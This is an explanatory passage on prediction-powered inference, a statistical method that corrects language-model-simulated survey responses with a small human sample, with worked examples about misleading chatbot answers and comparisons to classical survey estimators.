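# Prediction-powered inference with simulated and human participants

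## Why not let simulated participants replace people?

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method for estimating a quantity in a population, such as the share of people who hold a belief, from many easily produced predictions and a small number of real observations. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and social scientists soon adapted it to studies of human behaviour. In these studies, a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predicts how people would answer a survey or react to a text. Researchers also put the same questions to a small number of people and use their answers to correct the predictions.

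Collecting the human answers is the slow and expensive part. Simulated participants cost almost nothing, don't tire of long questionnaires and aren't harmed by misleading texts. If they could replace people, PPI would be unnecessary. By October 2026, several start-ups were working on replacing people with simulated participants and researchers had written hundreds of papers on the idea, according to the computer scientist Recht (2026) in *Frontiers in Making up People*.

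### How a simulated response comes about

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about treating a cold, and its developer wants to know what share of readers wrongly believe, after reading the answer, that antibiotics would help. To simulate one reader, a researcher gives a language model a prompt containing a profile (say, a 58-year-old woman in Ohio who left school at 18), the chatbot's answer and a survey question about antibiotics. The prompt asks how this person would reply after reading the answer. The model's output, reduced to a yes or a no, is a simulated response. Repeating this with a thousand profiles produces a data set in the same format as a survey of a thousand people.

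The profile can be brief or detailed. A persona is a short list of characteristics such as age, gender and education, so the model predicts how a type of person would answer. A digital twin represents one particular person. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin's prompt as containing an archive of that person's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts and other personal information. A twin can be tested more strictly than a persona, because its prediction ought to match one known person's answer, not just the average for people of that age and education.

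Two groups have published early results for twins at scale. Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people and built a twin from each transcript. Toubia and colleagues built twins of 2,058 people from their answers to a long battery of questions. People often change their answer when asked the same question twice, so both groups divided the twins' accuracy by people's consistency with their own answers. By this measure, the interview twins scored 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running US opinion survey, and the questionnaire twins scored 88% on behavioural economics experiments. According to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the questionnaire twins matched 72% of answers before this adjustment, which implies that people matched their own answers about 82% of the time. How good 72% is depends on the question, because always guessing the majority answer might do as well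 where most people agree. More recently, Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reported on a new study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the individuals behind them.

### Bias, variance and coverage

The exact quantity that a study tries to estimate is its estimand. For the chatbot's answer about colds it is

θ = P(Y = 1),

where Y is 1 if a reader ends up with the false belief and 0 if not, and where the probability runs over a stated population, perhaps all US adults who would ask a chatbot about a cold. The detail matters. With a different population, a different wording of the answer or a week's delay before the survey question, θ would be a different number.

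An estimate can miss θ because of variance or bias. Variance is the scatter in estimates from one sample to the next. For example, another thousand readers would give a slightly different share. Bias is the gap between θ and the average estimate over all possible samples. Researchers express their uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. A sound 95% interval contains θ in 95 of every 100 repeated studies. The actual proportion of intervals that contain θ is called coverage.

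For a share p̂ from N responses, the textbook 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √( p̂(1 − p̂) / N ).

The width of a confidence interval reflects only variance. Suppose 20% of real readers would hold the false belief after reading, but the model predicts it for only 14% of profiles. A researcher who treats the simulated responses as human responses would get the following results.

| Simulated responses | Typical 95% interval | Coverage of the true 20% |
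|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.4% to 23.6% | about 72% |
| 500 | 11.0% to 17.0% | about 4% |
| 50,000 | 13.7% to 14.3% | practically 0% |

More data make the interval less trustworthy. With 50 responses it is wide enough to take in the truth fairly often, and with 50,000 it is a very precise estimate of the wrong number. The expected squared error of the estimate shows why:

bias² + variance = 0.06² + (0.14 × 0.86) / N.

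Only the last term shrinks as N grows. The typical error falls from 6.2 percentage points at 500 responses to 6.0 at 50,000 and stays at about 6.0 beyond that.

Real simulations behave similarly. When Morris, Leff and Enns went from 500 to 5,000 simulated respondents in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Verasight, which published their study, sells human surveys and so has an interest in the result, but the same pattern follows from the algebra for any biased simulator. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* explains that even an infinite number of predictions would recover only a treatment's effect on the language model, which is a different estimand from its effect on users.

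Simulated studies replicate well, but that doesn't justify using them in place of people. *Consistently Wrong*, a 2026 post on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes an experiment in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated one survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. They generated 21 simulated data sets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and collected three human samples as a benchmark. Over time, the simulated samples became good at reproducing their own results, but not equally good at reproducing people's. Agreement between two runs of a simulator is evidence of low variance but provides little information about bias.

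### How far off are the predictions?

The size of the bias depends heavily on the question. In tests by Morris and colleagues, one simulated panel came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party voters preferred for Congress. On questions that were more recent or had drawn less attention, it missed by as much as 12.8 points. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, so a model can get that figure right from published polls without being able to simulate a voter. Newer models, combinations of models and live news did not improve the answers, and some made them worse.

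In 2026 the Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, tested whether digital twins, a type of AI-simulated respondent, could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reported in September that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reported that they also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and portrayed some answers as nearly universal. These two distortions are a problem for studies of a chatbot's readers, because researchers often want to know which readers an answer misleads.

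Researchers have known for a long time, by the standards of this field, that simulated people disagree with each other too little. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee (2024) had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate 11 social and political groups. The average ratings came close to those in the American National Election Study, but the individual ratings varied less than real ones. That alone can spoil an analysis, because the width of a confidence interval depends on the spread of the responses. Answers that cluster too tightly give an interval that is too narrow, even if the mean is right.

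Bias in simulated responses may matter less in experiments than in polls, because an experiment estimates a difference between two conditions and any bias common to both cancels out. In the largest comparison so far, Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) reran 156 randomly selected psychology and management experiments with language models in place of the participants. Hullman and colleagues report that the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects (the average difference that one manipulated factor makes). But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in humans.

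The 83% rate makes the 81% rate much less informative, because a significant result is evidence for an effect only if it is more likely when the effect exists than when it does not. If one model had both rates, a significant result would be about equally likely in either case (0.81 / 0.83 ≈ 0.98), and a researcher would learn almost nothing from it. This is the most pessimistic reading of the figures, since both are maxima that vary with the model, and some of the "null" effects may be real ones that the human samples were too small to detect. Even so, the figures are a poor basis for replacing participants. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the share of main effects that the models reproduced fell from 77% to 42%.

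Simulated effects can also be the wrong size, sometimes too large and sometimes too small. Cui and colleagues found that they were larger on average than human effects, as did Hewitt and colleagues in a comparison of 70 preregistered survey experiments. Spotify's researchers found smaller effects when they used thousands of archived A/B tests in which the news site Upworthy had shown different readers different headlines for the same story. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to predict how often readers would click, and its raw predictions recovered 39% of the headlines' effect on people. Researchers therefore can't apply one standard correction to simulated effects, because they would need to shrink the effects in the first two comparisons and more than double those in the Upworthy tests.

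### Why accurate predictions can still mislead

Some of these results come from models that are now old, and newer ones may well predict better, but estimates can be biased even when most predictions are correct. Egami and colleagues (2024) ran a computer simulation in which predicted yes-or-no labels matched the human labels 90% of the time. Hullman and colleagues report that using the predicted labels in a regression gave an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and that the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

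The reason is that the errors varied with the covariates, meaning the characteristics of people or texts that the regression included. Suppose half the readers of the chatbot's answer have medical training, and the false belief takes hold in 10% of the trained readers and 30% of the untrained. The simulation is 90% accurate in each group, but it wrongly assigns the false belief to 10% of the trained readers and wrongly clears 10% of the untrained. It then predicts a share of 20% in both groups, which gives the correct overall share of 20% but hides the 20-point gap between the groups.

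In symbols, let Z be 1 for a trained reader and 0 for an untrained one, let Ŷ be the simulated response, and let ε = Ŷ − Y be its error. Regressing the human responses on Z estimates the slope β₁ in

Y = β₀ + β₁Z + η,

where η is whatever Z leaves unexplained. Here β₁ is −0.20. Regressing the simulated responses on Z gives instead

β₁ + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z) = −0.20 + 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.

The estimate of β₁ is wrong even though the average error is zero. If Z instead recorded which of two versions of the answer a reader saw, β₁ would be the effect of rewriting the answer, and the same kind of error would hide the fact that a rewrite misleads people. In the 2025 blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman calls such errors "not at all implausible". They arise whenever a model is more accurate for certain types of participants, or for scenarios closer to its training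 data. Pew's larger errors for Republicans and Black adults fit that description.

Ludwig and colleagues (2025) worked out two conditions under which a researcher could substitute simulated responses for human ones without correction.

No training leakage means that the model has not trained on any of the scenarios to which the researcher wants to generalise. If it has, success on a published experiment may be a matter of recall, and is no guide to a new experiment. Write S for the population of relevant scenarios and T for the training texts. The requirement is that the two do not overlap:

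S ∩ T = ∅.

The model's average error on the scenarios where human data exist is then a fair estimate of its average error over all of S.

Preserved moment conditions are harder to satisfy. Statisticians define most estimands as the value that makes some population average, called a moment, equal to zero. Substituting simulated responses must leave every such average as it was. Let X stand for everything that goes into the analysis (the text, the treatment, the reader's characteristics), let V(X) be the expected human response given X, let V̂(X) be the expected simulated response, and let g be the function whose average defines the estimand. The condition is

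E[g(V̂(X), X; θ)] = E[g(V(X), X; θ)] for every possible value of θ.

For a simple share, g is V(X) − θ, and the condition reduces to E[V̂(X)] = E[V(X)], which means the simulated share must equal the human share. For a regression slope, E[Zε] must also be 0. The simulation of trained and untrained readers meets the condition for the share but not for the slope, because E[Zε] is 0.05.

Researchers can reduce leakage, for instance by using a model with published training data or by studying texts newer than the model's training cut-off. Few have done so, and in a sample of 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed, only one compared models with people on novel scenarios. The moment condition has no similar remedy, because verifying that the simulated share equals the human share requires knowing the human share. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who was confident that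 the two were equal would no longer need the simulation.

Spotify's researchers used the Upworthy headlines to test whether they could learn a model's errors from past experiments and subtract them in new ones. A linear correction gave an estimate 3.8 standard errors from the human benchmark, while more flexible machine-learning corrections came within sampling error of it. So the approach can work, but headlines are close to an ideal case because there are thousands of past tests, all of one type, on short texts that resemble one another. The correction carries over only if predictions relate to human behaviour in the new experiment as they did in the old ones, and nobody can check that for an untried kind of treatment. PPI avoids this extrapolation by collecting human responses to the text under study.

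### Simulation as exploration

Simulation can still help decide what to study before testing it with real people. A developer with forty drafts of an answer could simulate readers' reactions to all of them and test only the five most promising with real readers. Researchers have also proposed using simulation to find confusing survey questions before any participant sees them, choose which published findings most need replication, and generate fake data to test an analysis plan. Spotify recommends using predictions to filter out weak ideas before they take up a slot for a real experiment.

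The savings may be smaller than they look. Effects in social science are usually small, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.35, and a slight bias in the model can obscure them. Manning and colleagues (2024) compared simulated and expected effects along 12 causal paths in scenarios such as bargaining over a mug. The simulation got the direction right for 10, and both failures were among the smaller effects. If a simulation is used to screen drafts for harm and wrongly clears a harmful one, that draft may never be tested on people. Wrongly flagging a draft is less serious because it only leads to one unnecessary human test.

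Recht has a more basic doubt about whether simulated responses measure anything. On this view, a measurement must refer to something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast predicts an outcome that has not happened yet. Recht calls language models "excellent" for prediction, and cites new work by Eva Vivalt in which the models predicted the results of randomised trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. But Recht sees no reason to regard a digital twin as an accurate simulation of a person. Recht also questions human polls, asking which of Pew's simulated and real samples is right when they disagree, and why anyone should trust an online survey panel.

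Election predictions can be checked against the ballot count. In 14 US Senate races in 2026, simulated survey data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root mean squared error), compared with 6.4 points for same-day polling averages, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. The human polls were more accurate, but still not very accurate. There is no equivalent count for a false belief about antibiotics. The closest available standard is what readers say when asked, and no statistical method can fix a bad survey question. Recht's distinction suggests a sensible division of labour, which PPI adopts by using the model only for prediction and relying on people for measurement.

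## How does a small human sample correct biased predictions?

Suppose the developer rewrites the answer about colds and shows the new version to a random sample of 400 likely readers. Afterwards, 12% of them wrongly believe that antibiotics would help. These 400 people are the labelled sample. The unlabelled sample is 10,000 other people from the same population, whose profiles the developer has but who have not seen the answer. A language model receives all 10,400 profiles, one at a time, and estimates the probability that each person would hold the false belief after reading the answer. (PPI also works with yes-or-no predictions, but a probability carries more information.) The predictions average 0.20 in the labelled sample and 0.21 in the unlabelled sample.

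The model clearly overestimates the harm. For the 400 people whose answers the developer knows, it predicted 20% and the real figure was 12%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, named this average error the rectifier. Here it is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. The simplest correction assumes that the model is off by about as much for the other 10,000 people, and subtracts the rectifier from their mean prediction:

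0.21 − (0.20 − 0.12) = 0.13.

In general, let Ȳ be the mean human response, f̄_L the mean prediction in the labelled sample and f̄_U the mean prediction in the unlabelled sample. The original PPI estimator is

θ̂ = f̄_U − (f̄_L − Ȳ).

The same three numbers can be regrouped:

θ̂ = Ȳ − (f̄_L − f̄_U) = 0.12 − (0.20 − 0.21) = 0.13.

In this form, the estimate starts from the human mean, and the predictions only adjust it. Judging by the predictions, the 400 readers happened to be slightly harder to mislead than the other 10,000, so the estimate goes up by a point. The predictions affect the estimate only through this chance difference between the two groups, because the overall level of harm they predict cancels out.

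If the model is a mediocre judge of who is easily misled, the developer should make only part of this adjustment. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore gave the predictions a weight λ (lambda):

θ̂_λ = Ȳ − λ(f̄_L − f̄_U).

The estimator does not use the predictions when λ = 0 and is the original PPI estimator when λ = 1. Power tuning means choosing the λ that minimizes the estimator's variance, and PPI with power tuning is called PPI++.

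### Why the bias cancels

Let μ_f be the average prediction that the model would make over the whole population. Both samples come at random from that population, and the same model with the same prompt makes predictions for both. So f̄_L and f̄_U each have the expected value μ_f, and

E[θ̂_λ] = E[Ȳ] − λ(μ_f − μ_f) = θ.

This calculation does not require the model to be accurate. If the model added 30 points to every prediction, both averages would rise by 30 points and their difference would stay the same. If it returned random numbers, the difference would be noise that averages out to zero. Even if the model gave its highest probabilities to the readers who are hardest to mislead, the estimate would still be unbiased, and a negative λ would make those reversed predictions useful.

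This argument assumes that the researcher fixes λ in advance. In practice, researchers estimate λ from the same responses they analyse, which brings back a little bias. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the order of magnitude of this bias as 1/n, where n is the number of people in the labelled sample. The standard error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias soon becomes negligible by comparison as n grows. The argument also requires that the two samples represent the same population and that the model has not learned from the labelled responses. Either condition can fail in a real study, and adding simulated responses does not fix either problem.

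### How much weight the predictions deserve

The human mean is already unbiased on its own, so predictions are worth adding only if they reduce the variance. Write N for the size of the unlabelled sample. Since the two samples are independent,

Var(θ̂_λ) = Var(Y − λf)/n + λ² Var(f)/N

= (1/n) [ Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ²(1 + n/N) Var(f) ].

The first term in the brackets is the variance from the human sample alone. The second is the reduction in variance from predictions that correlate with people's real responses. The third is the noise the predictions add. The reduction is proportional to λ and the noise to λ², so giving the predictions too much weight can make the variance higher than with the human sample alone.

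The original method, which fixes λ at 1, can give a less precise estimate than the human sample alone. When the unlabelled sample is very large, the method improves precision only if Var(f) is less than 2Cov(Y, f) (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*). In the running example, suppose the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.35 with the human responses. Then Var(f) is 0.040 and 2Cov(Y, f) is 0.045, so the method helps only slightly. If another model's predictions had the same correlation but a standard deviation of 0.3, Var(f) would be 0.090 and 2Cov(Y, f) would be 0.068. An estimate from 400 readers and 10,000 of that model's simulated responses would be only as precise as one from 323 readers alone.

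Power tuning prevents this. Setting the derivative of the variance with respect to λ to zero gives

λ* = Cov(Y, f) / [ (1 + n/N) Var(f) ].

Cov(Y, f)/Var(f) is the slope from an ordinary regression of human responses on predictions. The factor 1 + n/N reduces it slightly because the unlabelled sample is finite, so its mean prediction is itself a little uncertain. With this λ, the variance becomes

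Var(θ̂_λ*) = [Var(Y)/n] × [ 1 − ρ² N/(n + N) ],

where ρ is the correlation between human responses and predictions. This is the PPI correlation for a mean. Since ρ² cannot be negative, the best-weighted estimate can't be less precise than the human mean.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic tested PPI++ in a simulation. They drew outcomes with a variance of 1 and made predictions by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2. PPI++ performed like the original PPI at a noise level of 0.1 and much like the labelled data alone at 2. At a noise level of 1, it clearly beat both, as the variance formula predicts. The prediction errors then have the same variance as the outcomes, so λ = 1 gains nothing, but λ = 0.5 halves the variance. At a noise level of 2, λ = 1 would quadruple the variance, whereas the best weight, λ = 0.2, reduces it by a fifth.

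The guarantee that tuning never hurts holds for large samples. In a small sample, the estimate of λ is noisy, and this noise can add slightly more error than weak predictions remove. Song and colleagues cite a result by Mani and colleagues (2025) that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats the human mean only if the absolute value of the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With 400 readers, this threshold is 0.05, which is easy to exceed, but with 20 readers it is 0.24, which many simulations might not reach.

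### The running example in full

The human responses are zeros and ones with a mean of 0.12, so their standard deviation is √(0.12 × 0.88) = 0.325. The best weight is

λ = (0.35 × 0.325) / (1.04 × 0.2) = 0.547,

and the estimate is

0.12 − 0.547 × (0.20 − 0.21) = 0.12547.

Its standard error is

√[ (0.1056/400) × (1 − 0.35² × 10,000/10,400) ] = √(0.000264 × 0.882) = 0.01526.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the interval in the last row below.

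| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated responses alone | 0.210 | 0.206 to 0.214 | 0.8 points |
| 400 human responses alone | 0.120 | 0.088 to 0.152 | 6.4 points |
| PPI, λ = 1 | 0.130 | 0.099 to 0.161 | 6.3 points |
| PPI++, λ = 0.55 | 0.125 | 0.096 to 0.155 | 6.0 points |

The simulated responses alone give by far the narrowest interval, but it does not overlap any of the other three. PPI++ avoids that error, but its use of 10,000 simulated responses makes the interval only 6% narrower than the one from the human sample alone.

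### What the predictions are worth in people

It is easier to judge such a gain as a number of participants. The effective sample size is the number of human participants that would give the same precision without any predictions. The variance of a mean is inversely proportional to the sample size, so the formula follows directly from the one above:

n_eff = n / [ 1 − ρ² N/(n + N) ].

In the example this is 400/0.882 = 453. The simulated responses have done the work of 53 extra readers. This way of stating the benefit comes from Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, who propose treating a language model's predictions as "potentially informative observations" and human participants as the gold standard. (Broska and Howes include the factor N/(n + N) in the correlation itself, so their version of ρ is slightly lower, at 0.343 in the example.)

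As N grows, N/(n + N) approaches 1 and the effective sample size approaches a ceiling of n/(1 − ρ²). The table gives an example with a labelled sample of 400.

| ρ | 400 simulated responses | 10,000 simulated responses | Ceiling, n/(1 − ρ²) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 419 | 438 | 440 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 457 | 527 | 533 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 530 | 756 | 784 | 96% |
| 0.9 | 672 | 1,809 | 2,105 | 426% |

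At low correlations, enlarging the unlabelled sample soon adds little. In the running example, a million more simulated responses would raise the effective sample size from 453 to 456. A better model would help much more, because the gain depends on the square of the correlation. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 more than triples the largest possible gain, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 more than quadruples it.

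Correlations near 0.9 are probably out of reach for most questions about individual people. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) cites the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best models explained about 23% of the variance in material hardship, 19% in school grades, and less in the other outcomes. Explaining 23% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.48, at which predictions can add at most the equivalent of about 30% more human participants. These models had far more information about each person than a short persona contains, though they were not language models simulating survey answers.

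Wei and Zhu conclude from the same arithmetic that even a weak model can help. A model that explains only 10% of the variance can increase the effective sample size by 11%, though it is almost useless for predicting what one person will do. If it explains 20%, the increase is 25%. When interviews are expensive and predictions cost almost nothing, even the smaller gain may be worth having.

### Why ranking matters and calibration doesn't

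PPI++ benefits from predictions that are higher for readers who are more likely to be misled, even if those predictions are poorly calibrated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 12% of the readers given a 12% risk are misled. Suppose 12% of all readers are misled and a model predicts exactly 12% for each of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, but f̄_L and f̄_U are always equal, so the adjustment is zero and the predictions contribute nothing. Now suppose another model predicts 60% for most readers and 90% for those who are in fact more likely to be misled. These predictions are far too high, but the difference between f̄_L and f̄_U can show when the labelled sample contains too few susceptible people, and PPI++ uses that difference to adjust the estimate.

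Adding a constant to all the predictions, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves ρ unchanged. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) shows that after power tuning, the variance depends on the predictions only through ρ². A researcher who learns from earlier studies that a model's predictions are 8 points too high therefore gains nothing in a large sample by subtracting 8 points beforehand, because the rectifier and λ already correct for the error.

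This changes which faults in a simulator matter. The lack of spread that Bisbee found in simulated responses is harmless here, as long as it is uniform. If the predictions in the running example had a standard deviation of 0.1 rather than 0.2, λ would double to 1.09 and the result would be the same. The simulated panel that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on presidential approval might still be useless for PPI++, because a nearly correct average doesn't show whether its individual predictions distinguished supporters from opponents.

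Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, so it depends on more than whether the predictions are in the right order. Suppose readers fall into three equally large types, whose real risks of being misled are 2%, 4% and 30%, and a model predicts 20%, 50% and 80%. The order is right, but the model places the middle type halfway between the other two, when its real risk is close to the first type's. The correlation between the predictions and individual responses is 0.35. Replacing the predictions with the real risks would raise the correlation to 0.39 and the effective sample size from 454 to 470.

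No shift or rescaling can achieve this, because the relationship is curved. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that recalibration can improve on a power-tuned estimate only by correcting such curvature. Few studies have enough labelled data to learn the curve, so Emmenegger and colleagues learn it from related tasks and compute the rectifier from the task at hand. Their method fits a curve that never falls, which suits a model whose predictions are in the right order but wrongly spaced.

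The example with three types of reader also shows why high correlations are so hard to reach with yes-or-no outcomes. Even with the exact risk of every type, the correlation is only 0.39. Most people in the riskiest type are not misled, and if the profile doesn't help identify those who will be, no model can do better from the profile alone. A digital twin might do better because its prompt contains facts that distinguish people within a type, but how much better depends on how relevant those facts are to the question.

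### Regression coefficients and quantiles

The same correction works for other estimands. Let g again be the function whose population average is zero at the true value of θ. A researcher who had only human data would look for the θ that makes the average of g zero in the labelled sample. PPI++ instead solves

ḡ_L(Y; θ) − λ [ ḡ_L(f; θ) − ḡ_U(f; θ) ] = 0,

where ḡ_L(Y; θ) is the average of g over the labelled sample with human responses, ḡ_L(f; θ) is the average over the same people with predictions in their place, and ḡ_U(f; θ) is the average over the unlabelled sample. The bracket has an expected value of zero for the same reason as before. Putting in g = Y − θ gives back the estimator for a mean.

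For a linear regression with λ = 1, the calculation takes three steps:

1. Regress the predictions on the covariates in the unlabelled sample.
2. Regress the prediction errors, f − Y, on the same covariates in the labelled sample.
3. Subtract the second set of coefficients from the first.

This correction fixes the estimate in the earlier example of readers with and without medical training, where the true shares were 10% and 30% but the simulation predicted 20% for both. Regressing the predictions on training gives a slope of 0. The predictions are 10 points too high for trained readers and 10 points too low for the others, so regressing the errors on training gives a slope of 0.20. Subtracting the second slope from the first gives 0 − 0.20 = −0.20, the true difference. In a real study, both regressions would have sampling error, but neither would be biased.

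For the median, suppose readers rate from 0 to 100 how sure they are that antibiotics would help. The median is the rating that half of them do not exceed, so g is 1 − 0.5 for a rating at or below θ and 0 − 0.5 for a rating above it. The researcher tries candidate values of θ, such as 30. In the unlabelled sample, 60% of the simulated ratings are 30 or lower. In the labelled sample, 59% of the simulated ratings are 30 or lower but only 49% of the human ones are, so the simulation overstates this share by 10 percentage points. The corrected share is 60 − 10 = 50%, which makes 30 the estimated median. The confidence interval consists of all the candidates whose corrected share is close enough to 50% that sampling error could explain the difference. The same method works for other quantiles, with a different target share.

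The original PPI had to test a grid of candidate values, which is practical for one number but not for a logistic regression with ten coefficients, where the number of combinations becomes enormous. PPI++ instead computes a single estimate and its standard error, which makes it fast enough for the regressions that social scientists ordinarily run.

Each estimand has its own λ and its own PPI correlation. For a regression slope, each person's contribution to the slope with human data must correlate with their contribution with simulated data. A model that helps with one estimand may therefore be useless for another. Wei and Zhu warn that a predictor that makes the estimate of an average more precise may do little to improve the estimated association between the outcome and a demographic characteristic, and they recommend judging predictors by the estimand rather than by their general accuracy.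 Experiments involve further choices because they compare groups, and van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derived a family of estimators for average treatment effects.

### An old estimator and a new kind of prediction

Statisticians were correcting predictions with samples long before language models existed. A statistical office might know the size of every farm in the country, but the harvest of only the few hundred it has surveyed. It can predict every farm's harvest from its size, average the predictions, and add the average error (actual minus predicted harvest) on the surveyed farms. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman described this difference estimator in 1976. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the difference estimator and the PPI estimator for a mean have identical formulas. PPI++ corresponds to another classical tool, the generalised regression (GREG) estimator.

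| Prediction-powered inference | Survey sampling |
|---|---|
| Labelled sample | Sample |
| Unlabelled sample | Finite population, or the first phase of a two-phase sample |
| Prediction from a machine-learning model | Fitted value from a working model |
| Rectifier | Mean residual (with the opposite sign) |
| λ | Regression coefficient |
| PPI estimator | Difference estimator |
| PPI++ estimator | GREG estimator |

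The last pair make the same correction with different coefficients. The GREG coefficient is the plain regression slope, 0.569 in the running example, while λ is that slope divided by 1 + n/N, or 0.547. But GREG compares the labelled sample with all 10,400 people, rather than only the other 10,000. This makes the difference between the two mean predictions smaller by the same factor, so both calculations raise the human mean by 0.0055.

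Survey statisticians usually want an interval for the average of a fixed list of people, while PPI treats the list as a sample from a larger population and gives an interval for that population's average. If the developer cared only about these 10,400 people, the margin of error would be 2.93 points instead of 2.99. Mozer considers such differences negligible when the unlabelled sample is much larger than the labelled one. They matter more in small experiments whose effects vary from person to person.

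Prediction-powered inference also has roots in the statistics of missing data, where the 10,000 people in the unlabelled sample would be treated as participants whose answers are missing. In the 1990s, Robins, Rotnitzky and colleagues developed estimators that fill in a prediction for everyone and then correct it with the observed answers, giving more weight to people who were unlikely to be observed. These estimators are doubly robust, meaning they converge on the right answer if either the model of the outcome or the model of who gets observed is correct. For a mean with random labelling, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic show that an estimator of this type is PPI++ with λ = 1/(1 + n/N), or 0.96 in the example. Song and colleagues point out that standard PPI is not doubly robust, because it assumes that everyone had the same chance of entering the labelled sample. If less susceptible readers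 were more likely to take part, standard PPI would have no model of participation to correct for this.

Power tuning uses an older idea from computer simulation. People who run simulations have long reduced noise by adding a control variate, a quantity that is known to average zero and that correlates with their error. The term λ(f̄_L − f̄_U) is a control variate. Emmenegger and colleagues trace the method of choosing the best weight back to at least 1982.

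Wang, McCormick and Leek proposed post-prediction inference, the immediate predecessor of PPI, in 2020. Their method uses a labelled sample to learn how real outcomes relate to predicted ones, then applies that relationship to the unlabelled sample. It works if the remaining errors are unrelated to the covariates, an assumption that failed for readers with and without medical training. Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, including two of the method's inventors, tested the consequences of such a failure in *A Moment-Based Generalization to Post-Prediction Inference* (2025). One of their simulations used 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled observations, with a true slope of zero.

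| Method | Coverage of the 95% interval | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 0% | 0.110 |
| Post-prediction inference | 15% | 0.202 |
| Labelled data alone | 94% | 0.203 |
| PPI | 95% | 0.276 |
| PPI++ | 94% | 0.202 |

Both versions of PPI restored coverage, but untuned PPI gave a wider interval than the labelled data alone. PPI++ gave an interval about as wide as the one from those data, because these predictions added almost no information.

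Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues released PPI in January 2023 and tested it on data about proteins, galaxies, genes, forests and census records. They compared how many labelled examples PPI and the classical method needed to reach a conclusion. To establish that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, PPI needed people to classify 189 images, while the classical method needed 449. An analysis of incomes needed 177 labelled examples with PPI and 282 with the classical method. The predictions came from models built for such tasks, not from models simulating people answering questions.

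In June 2023, Egami, Hinck, Stewart and Wei presented a closely related method for social scientists who use language models to classify documents, called design-based supervised learning. The researchers choose at random which documents people will also classify, so they know every document's chance of selection and can use it in the correction. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) reports low bias and roughly correct coverage across 18 classification tasks. Broska, Howes and van Loon then carried the idea from classifying texts to predicting how people behave. Hullman and colleagues call this whole approach statistical calibration, in contrast to the attempts to make simulated participants so lifelike that nobody needs to correct them. (This is a different use of the word from calibrated probabilities, since here the researcher adjusts the estimate and not the model.)

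For a mean, PPI is largely a new name for an old method. The 2023 paper itself identifies its estimator for a mean as the difference estimator. *PPI++* claims novelty less carefully, describing survey methods that use auxiliary data as "limited to simple estimands" and as not using machine learning. Mozer notes that survey statisticians' working models can include random forests, a standard machine-learning technique, and cites a 2017 review of survey estimation with modern prediction methods.

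Mozer does credit PPI with several additions. It provides a single method for quantiles, regression coefficients and many other estimands, where survey sampling has mostly dealt with means and totals. It presents λ as a setting that researchers can choose and report, and it comes with easy-to-use software. It also treats the model as a black box, so the prediction can come straight from a text or a transcript, without a statistician first deciding which variables to extract. Simulated participants are usable only because of this last feature, since nobody can write down the formula by which a language model turns a life story into an answer.

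The older literature also has tools that users of PPI have barely begun to adopt. In 1934, Neyman showed how to divide a fixed number of interviews between groups by interviewing more people where the quantity of interest varies more. For PPI, this means collecting more human responses where the prediction errors vary more. If the model were reliable about readers with medical training and erratic about the rest, the developer could get a more precise estimate from the same total of 400 people by recruiting fewer trained readers and more untrained ones, then weighting the two groups by their real proportions.

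## How is an experiment with human and simulated participants designed?

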